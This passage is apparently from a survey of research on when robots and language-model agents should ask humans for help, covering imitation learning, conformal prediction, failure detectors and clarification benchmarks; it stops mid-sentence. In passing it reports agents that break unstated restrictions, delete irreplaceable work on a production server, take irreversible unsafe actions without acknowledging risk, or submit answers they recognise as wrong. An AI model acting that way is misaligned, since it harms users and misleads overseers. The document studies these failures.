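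After 10,000 steps of training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced this to 49. On a second task, stacking blocks, the robot succeeded 52 times with both tests, 8 times without the novelty test and 31 times without the risk test. With HG-DAgger, a human-gated method, it succeeded 57 times on the ring and 56 on the blocks. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage on the ring may come from extra data, because the supervisor supplied 6,840 actions in total under ThriftyDAgger and 4,392 under HG-DAgger.

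With a supervisor available, the trained robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at the ring task. It therefore asked for help well enough to succeed in the attempts it would have failed alone, but it had not learned to succeed consistently without help.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots that were threading rings. Between requests they played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs. A chime sounded when a robot needed help, and requests queued in order of arrival. Each session lasted 350 time steps. Participants didn't play the card game with HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. The other two methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, request help when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger then keeps the supervisor in control for longer.

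| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Mean idle time of robots (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the participants completed 80 percent more tasks and found 58 percent more pairs than with LazyDAgger. They reported less frustration and mental demand with these two methods than with HG-DAgger or with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them constantly. Hoque and colleagues argue that a predicted difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's is a poor reason to interrupt someone. An arm moving through empty space can take a different path from the supervisor's without harm, but the same difference during a grasp could make the grasp fail.

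The study measured how well people and robots worked together during a session, so it gives no evidence about what the robots retained. It was also small and used one simulated task.

### Learning when a person would step in

Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns to predict when a supervisor would intervene. An expert watches the first two runs and steps in when necessary. A network learns from the expert's actions to score any action in a given situation. It is trained to give −1 to the expert's action, and +1 to the action the robot would take in the same situation if the two differ by more than a set amount. As the robot's policy improves, fewer of its actions differ that much, so the scores fall in situations it has learned to handle.

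A second training rule pulls each score towards a discounted version of the highest score available at the next step. This raises the scores of situations that lead to trouble, so the robot can ask for help before the trouble starts. The robot asks when its score is above the 95th percentile of scores in situations it has handled alone, and takes back control when its action is close enough to the expert's.

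The paper claims a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of takeovers and in learning efficiency. The expert in this comparison was a neural network, not a human, trained for 20 million steps in the driving simulator. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time, and the researchers trained each method five times from different random starts. They took the best version from each run and tested it without the expert's help on 50 drives along roads absent from training. AIM's policy completed 82 percent of the drives and ThriftyDAgger's completed 58 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent. The expert completed 84 percent.

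Both methods used almost the whole allowance, and the expert was in control for slightly more of the steps with AIM (24 percent) than with ThriftyDAgger (21 percent). AIM's gain in driving therefore came from asking at more useful moments. AIM did save the expert effort in a second test, where an agent had to find its way through four rooms. It succeeded 63 percent of the time after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42 percent of the time after 2,000. Without the second training rule, AIM's success rate in driving fell to 57 percent.

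The artificial expert suited AIM unusually well because, in the first two runs, the expert stepped in whenever the robot's action differed from its own by more than a set amount, which is also how AIM labels its training examples. But a person may ignore a large difference that does no harm, or look away and miss a dangerous one. Hoque and colleagues' objection also applies to AIM, because it labels every large difference as a reason to intervene.

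### Conformal prediction

Each of these methods needs a threshold, and none of the thresholds comes with a guarantee about how often the robot will be wrong. Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee. It uses a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known answers, to convert a model's confidence scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability.

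Suppose a kitchen robot has nine past cases. In each, a developer notes the confidence that the model gave to the action that turned out to be correct:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10

Subtracting each from 1 gives a score for how badly the model did:

0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.90

The developer wants the set to contain the correct action at least 80 percent of the time, so the permitted error rate ε is 0.2. With N past cases, the method takes the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.65. In new cases, the set includes every action with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

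This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking 8 or lower, in which case its score is at most 0.65 and the correct action is in the set.

The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model gives lower confidence to correct actions, which lowers the cut-off and makes the sets larger. Stricter targets need more cases. With only nine cases, ε = 0.05 would require the tenth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include every action.

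### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person to choose between plans. In their system, KnowNo, a language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probability it assigns to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option.

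If the conformal set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. With the cut-off of 0.35 from the example above, confidences of 0.52 for plastic and 0.38 for metal would leave both in the set, so the robot would ask which one the person meant. With confidences of 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl would be in the set, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

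Tasks with several steps need a different calculation because small error rates add up. If each of ten steps were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed only 60 percent of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each past task by the lowest confidence that the model assigned to any correct step, then uses these scores to set the cut-off. If the correct step with the lowest confidence in a new task is above the cut-off, all the other correct steps are too, so the promised success rate applies to the whole task.

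The researchers calibrated KnowNo with 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. KnowNo asked for help on 58 percent of steps and got 76 percent of plans correct, against a target of 75 percent. A simpler method, which added options until their total confidence reached a set level, needed help on 72 percent of steps to reach the same success rate. Without help, 41 percent of plans were correct.

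The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85 percent. The robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed the task only 76 percent of the time, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person always answers correctly (q = 1).

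The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another where people phrase their instructions differently or own different objects, a problem called distribution shift.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose a robot meets an 80 percent success target and acts without asking in half of its cases. If all the errors fell in that half, the robot would be wrong in 40 percent of the cases where it acted alone. A designer who cares about unsupervised mistakes has to measure the error rate for those cases separately.

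KnowNo also has no limit on unnecessary requests for help. It asked for help in 67 percent of the kitchen cases. Switching to GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of content, raised that rate to 86 percent, though plans were still correct 87 percent of the time.

### When the expert changes

A fixed calibration set also goes out of date if people change what they want. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, describe ConformalDAgger, which adjusts its uncertainty as feedback arrives. Around each movement the robot plans, it keeps an interval that should contain the expert's choice 90 percent of the time. In a simplified form with one width w on each side, the update after each piece of feedback is

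w ← w + g(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the permitted miss rate and g sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and g = 1 cm, a miss widens w by 0.9 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.1 cm. The width is steady when there is one miss for every nine hits. If the expert keeps doing something unexpected, the interval grows until it passes a threshold and the robot requests help.

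Earlier versions of this update required feedback at every step. ConformalDAgger leaves the interval unchanged when there is no feedback, and otherwise divides g by the probability of receiving feedback at that step. If that probability is one in five, each adjustment is five times as large, which makes up for the steps without feedback.

In a simulation, an expert taught a robot to carry a cup to one place, then chose a new place in a later round. In that round, the share of steps under expert control rose from about 20 to 60 percent with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30 percent with EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger's policies had all learned the old destination, so their outputs tended to be similar. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was closer to what the expert now wanted. In a test with a physical arm that wiped a whiteboard, a person switched from straight strokes to zigzags.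 With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for help more often and then learned a clearer zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger.

ConformalDAgger did about as well as the alternatives when the expert's behaviour stayed the same or only the robot's starting position changed. Its guarantee covers the miss rate over many steps, but real tasks may end well before that rate settles.

It also depends on feedback that the robot didn't request. In both experiments, the expert supplied an action at about 20 percent of steps, regardless of the robot's uncertainty. Without this feedback, a robot with a narrow interval would make no requests, receive no feedback and never detect that the expert had changed.

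### Failure detection in general-purpose robot models

Most of the methods above suit a policy trained for one task. Robotics has since moved towards vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for many tasks. Training five copies of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power, so recent work looks for signals inside a single copy. The resulting detectors usually raise an alarm when a run is going wrong, and a designer can use that alarm to trigger a request for help.

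Seligmann and colleagues pair the Mahalanobis distance described earlier with a check on whether the robot keeps to its plans. A model typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The check averages the differences between the overlapping parts and divides by how far the robot is moving, because a 1 cm change matters more during a delicate insertion than during a wide swing. It also averages over time, since a single change of plan is normal. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold, and it adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

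In tests with two models on six physical tasks, the consistency check worked well when uncertainty made a robot's movements jerky. The feature distance was better at catching robots that kept repeating a failed action. Both methods can miss a robot that confidently stops or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* tries to catch these failures with Sentinel, which combines a consistency check with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress on the task.

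Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured progress with much less computation. They trained a linear formula to estimate what fraction of the task remains from a robot model's internal activations. In a successful demonstration of length T, the correct value at time t is 1 − t/T. During a run, the detector compares its estimate with 1 − t/μ, where μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task usually takes 40 seconds, half of it should remain after 20. An estimate of 0.8 at that point would mean that the robot is 0.3 behind schedule. A large enough lag triggers an alarm.

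The paper compared this detector with others on six simulated tasks. The detectors were then retrained on three tasks at a time and tested on the other three, although the robot model had trained on all six. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Detector trained on all tasks | Tasks new to the detector |
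|---|---|---|
| Novelty of camera images (two methods) | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Novelty of internal features | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Novelty detectors do badly on new tasks because everything about a new task looks unfamiliar, including success. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same with another robot model, OpenVLA. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance scored 67 percent on tasks it had trained on and 51 percent on new ones, averaging its accuracy on failed and successful runs. Detecting failures from the model's uncertainty about its own output was about as accurate as guessing on both, so a designer can't assume that a general-purpose model's confidence will show when it needs help.

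Physical robots are harder to monitor. The progress probe scored 0.92 at detecting failed moments in a task where a robot moved an open bag of candy, but 0.26 in one where it poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the model's activations. These scores are also unstable because each task had only 20 runs. A version of the probe trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on the coffee bean task.

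Park and colleagues' own detector learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. Training pushes the highest suspicion score in each failed run above the highest scores in successful runs, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. They set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction calibrated on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, and so limits how often the robot asks for help it doesn't need. KnowNo's calibration limits the share of cases in which the correct plan is missing, which is closer to limiting how often the robot fails to ask when it needs help. Two robots can therefore both have a 90 percent "conformal guarantee" even if one of them misses most of its failures.

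Many alarms also come late. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs, the progress probe had caught 19 percent of simulated failures by halfway through the run and 64 percent by the end. Someone alerted after the beans have spilled can clean up but can't prevent the spill. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to give earlier warning by predicting what a proposed action will lead to and estimating the risk of failure before the robot carries it out.

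## Getting language-model agents to ask the right questions

A robot usually needs help because it may be unable to carry out its task, whereas a language-model agent can often do the work but lacks a fact that only its user knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of overcrowded schools, and the database gives each school's enrolment and capacity but no definition of "overcrowded". The agent can choose a cut-off, write a valid query and return a plausible list. If the user had a different cut-off in mind, the list is wrong, and the agent can't find the right cut-off by thinking longer or trying again. In the cost rule, p is therefore low however capable the agent is, while q is high because the user can answer in a sentence.

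The agent may also have to start work before it can see that its instructions are incomplete. An instruction to filter by "overall rating" looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns. But *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, and that supplying related passages made them ask even less.

Many models guess unless they are encouraged to ask questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged 100 vague queries, and each thought at least 96 percent of them called for a question. Qwen3.5-27B asked a question for roughly 2 percent, though the people had an easier job because they saw the complete query beside the vague one. On programming tasks, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required. Letting them think for longer could improve their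 code but didn't make them ask more.

When agents do ask, they often ask late. Gulati and colleagues gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information and let them ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through and Claude halfway through. By then, an answer about the goal has lost most of its value. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but its rate could just as well be too low, because every task had missing information.

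### Planting gaps in solvable tasks

Scale Labs' April 2026 benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tests whether agents notice missing facts and ask about them. Its 300 tasks are split evenly between software engineering and writing database queries from plain-language questions. The developers chose tasks that leading models could already do well, so that failures would reflect poor judgement about asking rather than a lack of skill.

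Annotators then planted 1,131 gaps, an average of 3.8 per task. In 42 percent, a necessary fact is missing. Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, such as a reference to "the early days of the platform", and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

Each gap had to be realistic, block a correct solution and have one exact answer that appeared nowhere in the agent's files. The answer also had to be hard to guess. A timeout in milliseconds could qualify, but a limit of three retries for a failed connection could not, because an experienced programmer would choose three anyway. The answer to one gap could not reveal the answer to another.

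Independent auditors checked the gaps, and the developers then tested every task in two ways. The pass rate had to stay below 5 percent when agents lacked the answers, which showed that they couldn't rely on inference or luck. At least one model had to reach 85 percent when given all the answers, which showed that nothing else prevented success. The developers discarded any task that failed either test.

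The benchmark gives agents the altered task under three conditions: with nobody to ask, with a tool named ask_human(), or with every answer supplied at the start. Comparing the first and third conditions shows how much performance agents lose without the missing facts, and the second shows how much of that loss they can recover by asking.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, stands in for the human and compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Questions too broad to isolate one gap also count as irrelevant. If a question covers two gaps, the agent gets only one answer. According to human labels, 97 percent of the questions that the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91 percent of the relevant ones.

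### Ask-F1

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that target a real gap, so over-asking lowers it. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, so under-asking lowers it. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a set of tasks contains 10 gaps, and an agent asks 100 questions, 8 of which target different gaps. Its recall is 80 percent but its precision is 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent (2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88). The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44 percent. If the agent had found the same 8 gaps with 10 questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80 percent.

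Using the harmonic mean of precision and recall prevents an agent from scoring well by asking about everything, but it also sets a fixed trade-off between needless questions and missed ones. An agent with 80 percent precision and 40 percent recall scores 53 percent, the same as one with those figures reversed. If a needless question takes ten seconds and a wrong guess wastes a day, the second agent is much more useful.

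### Results

The table shows results for several models that had the ask_human() tool, with the other two conditions for comparison. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds (Pass@3).

| Condition or model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to ask (limit set by the developers) | – | – | – | under 5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
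| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 43% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| All answers supplied (range across models) | – | – | – | 75% to about 90% |

The scores are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap in a task. If an agent had a 50 percent chance of asking about each of four gaps, independently, it would ask about all four in only one attempt in 16. Given three attempts, it would have about an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once. With an 80 percent chance for each gap, that 18 percent would rise to 79 percent. A moderate improvement in asking can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks solved.

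All the models in the table except GPT-5.5 did better on database tasks than on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39 percent of the database tasks and 9 percent of the software tasks. Scale Labs suggests that models know so many common programming patterns that they fill in missing details with a familiar one, whereas they more easily notice when a business term is undefined.

The researchers used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures and found a different pattern in each model family. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. For example, when told to find badges for mentorship, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps.

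Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more problems but often submitted an answer anyway. On one database task, it reasoned that the request was impossible and then submitted an empty result. The researchers report that it recognized it was stuck in 45 percent of the failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure comes from only 20 database runs, in which it had nobody to ask. With ask_human() available, the figure was still 8 of 20 runs.

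Being able to ask someone questions made more difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least on database tasks. When it couldn't ask, 28 of its 50 failures in using software tools came from never taking the critical step, compared with 3 of 17 when it could. It asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36 percent of them targeted a gap. On software tasks, it asked 2.7 questions per task and the benefit disappeared.

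Newer models do far better. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 percent and Grok 4.7 with 76.0 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 percent. The leaderboard doesn't label this score, but it appears to be Pass@3. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3 percent, against 24 percent in the table above, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. Within the leaderboard, the best Claude score has doubled since Opus 4.6. A newer version isn't always better, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7 percent. The scores don't show whether the new models ask more precise questions or just more of them.

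The leaderboard runs almost every model in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The same tasks can produce very different results in other harnesses. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics* ran them in commercial coding tools and tuned the instructions to encourage better questions. The tuning raised Codex's Pass@3 from 7 to 53 percent but Claude Code's only from 3 to 15 percent. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. The choice of harness affected the rate of asking more than the choice of model did.

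### Training a model to ask

HiL-Bench also describes training an open model, Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Ask-F1 gives only one number at the end of a long run, so the researchers split it into smaller rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

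With these numbers, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward. A question with probability h of finding one is worth asking when 0.55h is greater than 0.1(1 − h), or when h is above about 15 percent. The reward therefore favours asking even when most questions will miss. A developer whose users find interruptions disruptive would need a larger penalty for misses.

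The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Each version also became better at asking about the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though the gains there were smaller. The model must therefore have learned something more general than a list of questions for one kind of task. It may still have learned to recognise this benchmark's style of gap, because training and testing used the same kinds of gap and the same simulated human.

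The answers themselves have little lasting value in tasks like these. A timeout chosen for one project probably won't suit the next, so retraining on it would teach the model nothing useful. But the model can retain the skill of noticing that a timeout is missing.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a smaller model in a similar way. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns exam questions into short conversations. In 400 of them, information that affects the answer is missing, such as a patient's age and medical history in a question about chest pain. Another 400 contain confident false claims that the model has to correct. A judge model plays the user and reveals missing information only if the tested model asks for it.

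Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2 to 61.5 percent. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21 to 68 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57 percent of the questions correctly but obtained every missing detail before only 12 percent of its answers, so most of its correct answers must have involved guessing or inference, which a benchmark that scored only the answers would not have shown.

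The trained model also asked more when it didn't need to. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the share of vague tasks on which it asked a question rose from 65 to 94 percent, but the share of clear tasks it handled without asking fell from 100 to 62.5 percent. The set seems to contain very few clear tasks, since all the published rates for them are multiples of one-eighth. Still, one would expect the model to ask more needless questions after training in which every training question had something wrong with it. *CLEAT* (2026) scores an agent on both kinds of task. Its trained agent asked questions on 85.6 percent of the vague tasks in IN3 and made the right decision on 84 percent of all tasks, vague and clear.

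### Choosing a useful question

For programming tasks, *CONTRA* (2026) keeps a possible question only if the answer could change what the agent does. To test this, it generates programs that assume different answers, runs them, and checks whether they behave differently. On ClarifyCodeBench, this method balanced precision and recall better than the alternatives with all four coding agents tested.

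The user also has to know the answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually describe what should have happened but may have no idea which function caused it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which questions users can answer about software tasks, and found that asking more questions often didn't improve results or made them worse. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained to ask questions that were both useful and answerable, did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions.

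### Tasks where asking is unnecessary or easy to overlook

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps in its instructions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would ask no questions when the instructions are complete. Low precision reveals bad questions, but only on tasks where the agent needs to ask some.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) pairs each ambiguous task with a clear one. In one clear task, an agent must predict the number of bicycle rentals, recorded in a column labelled "count". The ambiguous version renames the column "val_1", adds a plausible decoy called "val_2" and tells the agent to predict "value". Without a way to ask questions, five agents chose the wrong column on 39 to 63 percent of such tasks and almost never told the user about the ambiguity. When each agent could ask one question, GPT-5.4 chose the right column 71 percent of the time, up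 from 27 percent.

The researchers also tested two prompts with different instructions about asking questions. With the permissive prompt, agents asked questions on most ambiguous tasks but also on clear ones, often to check style preferences or facts they had already been given. With the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94 percent of the tasks with ambiguous columns and on none of the clear tasks. But when the missing fact was how the user would score the predictions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on only 5 percent of tasks with the conservative prompt, and GPT-5.4 asked on none. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both kinds of ambiguity.

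Agents are especially likely to overlook a missing restriction, because it doesn't stop them from working. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One gave full instructions, and the others made the goal, the context or the restrictions either ambiguous or absent. Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions.

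When agents weren't told the goal, they succeeded in 12.5 percent of runs, and answers to their questions would have raised this to 36.6 percent. When they weren't told about a restriction, such as a ban on opening protected files, they completed 77.5 percent of runs but broke the rule in every completed run. Answers would have raised their success rate from zero to only 3.2 percent, because the agents rarely asked questions. The rate was zero partly because the study judged agents by a rule they hadn't been told. But users also forget to mention rules, and an agent that asks only when it gets stuck won't discover them.

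### Simulated users and real ones

HiL-Bench's simulated human differs from a real user in ways that both raise and lower scores. It answers immediately and always has the right answer, which makes asking more useful than it would be with a real user. But it also rejects broad questions that a person might answer in part, and about 9 percent of relevant questions.

Other benchmarks simulate the user with a language model that converses freely, which introduces different errors. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the test cannot show whether the agent would have asked. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative,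 gave complete information early and rarely objected to mistakes, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with tests with real people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so developers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. HiL-Bench's fixed answers avoid some of this variation but leave out much of what makes real users difficult to question.

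### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Records of real use are limited because they don't list the facts an agent lacked. Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent's questions and users' interruptions both became more common as tasks grew more complex, with questions increasing faster.

Anthropic uses "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. In the main text, it says Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the summary, which CFA UK reposted, it says Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it on the most complex tasks. According to Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns on those tasks (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), and people interrupted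 in 7.1 percent, a ratio of 2.3. If Cosmic's 16.4 percent is right, the first comparison means that Claude Code asked in fewer than 8.2 percent of turns on the simplest tasks.

Across all tasks, people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in around 9 percent. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the agent's stops and people's interruptions by cause. The most common were:

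| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
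| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were for the kind of vague request that most benchmarks test. In some of the interruptions in the largest group, the user had to volunteer missing context that the agent probably should have asked for. But that group also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes, so it can't be used to measure how often the agent fails to ask when it should.

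Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. If complex tasks have longer turns, an agent that stopped at random every few dozen steps would also ask in a larger share of turns on those tasks, even if it had no sense of its own uncertainty. A better test would compare what the agent was about to do before each question with what it did after the answer, and count how often the answer changed its plan.

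## Asking before a mistake that cannot be undone

An answer can change an agent's plan only if it arrives before the agent acts. A user can correct a badly written database query afterwards, but nobody can restore a file if the agent deleted the only copy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of work.

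Noticing a mistake may not help an agent recover, even when a repair is possible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compared runs in which agents did and didn't notice their first mistake. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76 percent of runs whether or not they noticed. On computer-use tasks, they recovered in 18 percent of runs when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. In the same study, 75 percent of unsafe actions were irreversible, and agents took 97 percent of unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk.

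### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms that come with a performance guarantee try every action to see what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If it tries the wrong one, it learns which was right but can no longer switch.

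*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls irreversible mistakes traps. If the environment may contain traps, an agent cannot be guaranteed low regret, even if it knows that its environment is one of a finite number. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves and what a better policy would have achieved. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the end. To have that guarantee, they must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause.

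The risk of a final mistake also makes p, the chance of succeeding alone, hard to estimate. A delivery robot can estimate its chance of squeezing past a trolley by trying several times and sometimes getting wedged, but it can't estimate its chance on a staircase this way because a single fall could destroy it.

### PAINT

In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots by trial and error in places where they could get stuck. A robot arm might push a mug out of its reach and then need a person to put it back. Their method, PAINT, learns to recognise such irreversible states and requests a reset when the robot reaches one.

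At each reset, the person also labels states from the latest stretch of training as reversible or irreversible. They don't need to label every state, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. They can label the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from reversible to irreversible, and so on, which takes about 10 labels for a stretch of 1,000 steps.

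PAINT uses the labels to give irreversible states a reward r lower than any the task offers, and calculates their value as if the robot received r at every later step. Entering such a state then has a value of r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If r is −1 and γ is 0.99, the value is −100, so the robot learns to avoid these states. PAINT also uses the labels to train a classifier that estimates the probability that the current state is reversible. The robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5.

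The robots needed 80 resets when placing a mug and 124 when inserting a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Some earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. In a maze with trenches, PAINT used about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while two older methods needed a label for every state. Requests also became rarer as training went on.

Xie and colleagues call these requests proactive because nobody has to watch the robot. But the robot asks only after it gets stuck, and it learns which situations are dangerous by getting stuck dozens of times. That is acceptable when the mistake leaves a mug on the floor, but a robot that could fall down a staircase would have to ask before its first fall.

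### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask before any action. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a supervisor, whom they call a mentor. If it asks, it learns what the supervisor would do and does that. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. If μ₁ is the chance that the agent's action avoids one in round 1, μ₂ the chance in round 2 given that none has happened yet, and so on, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

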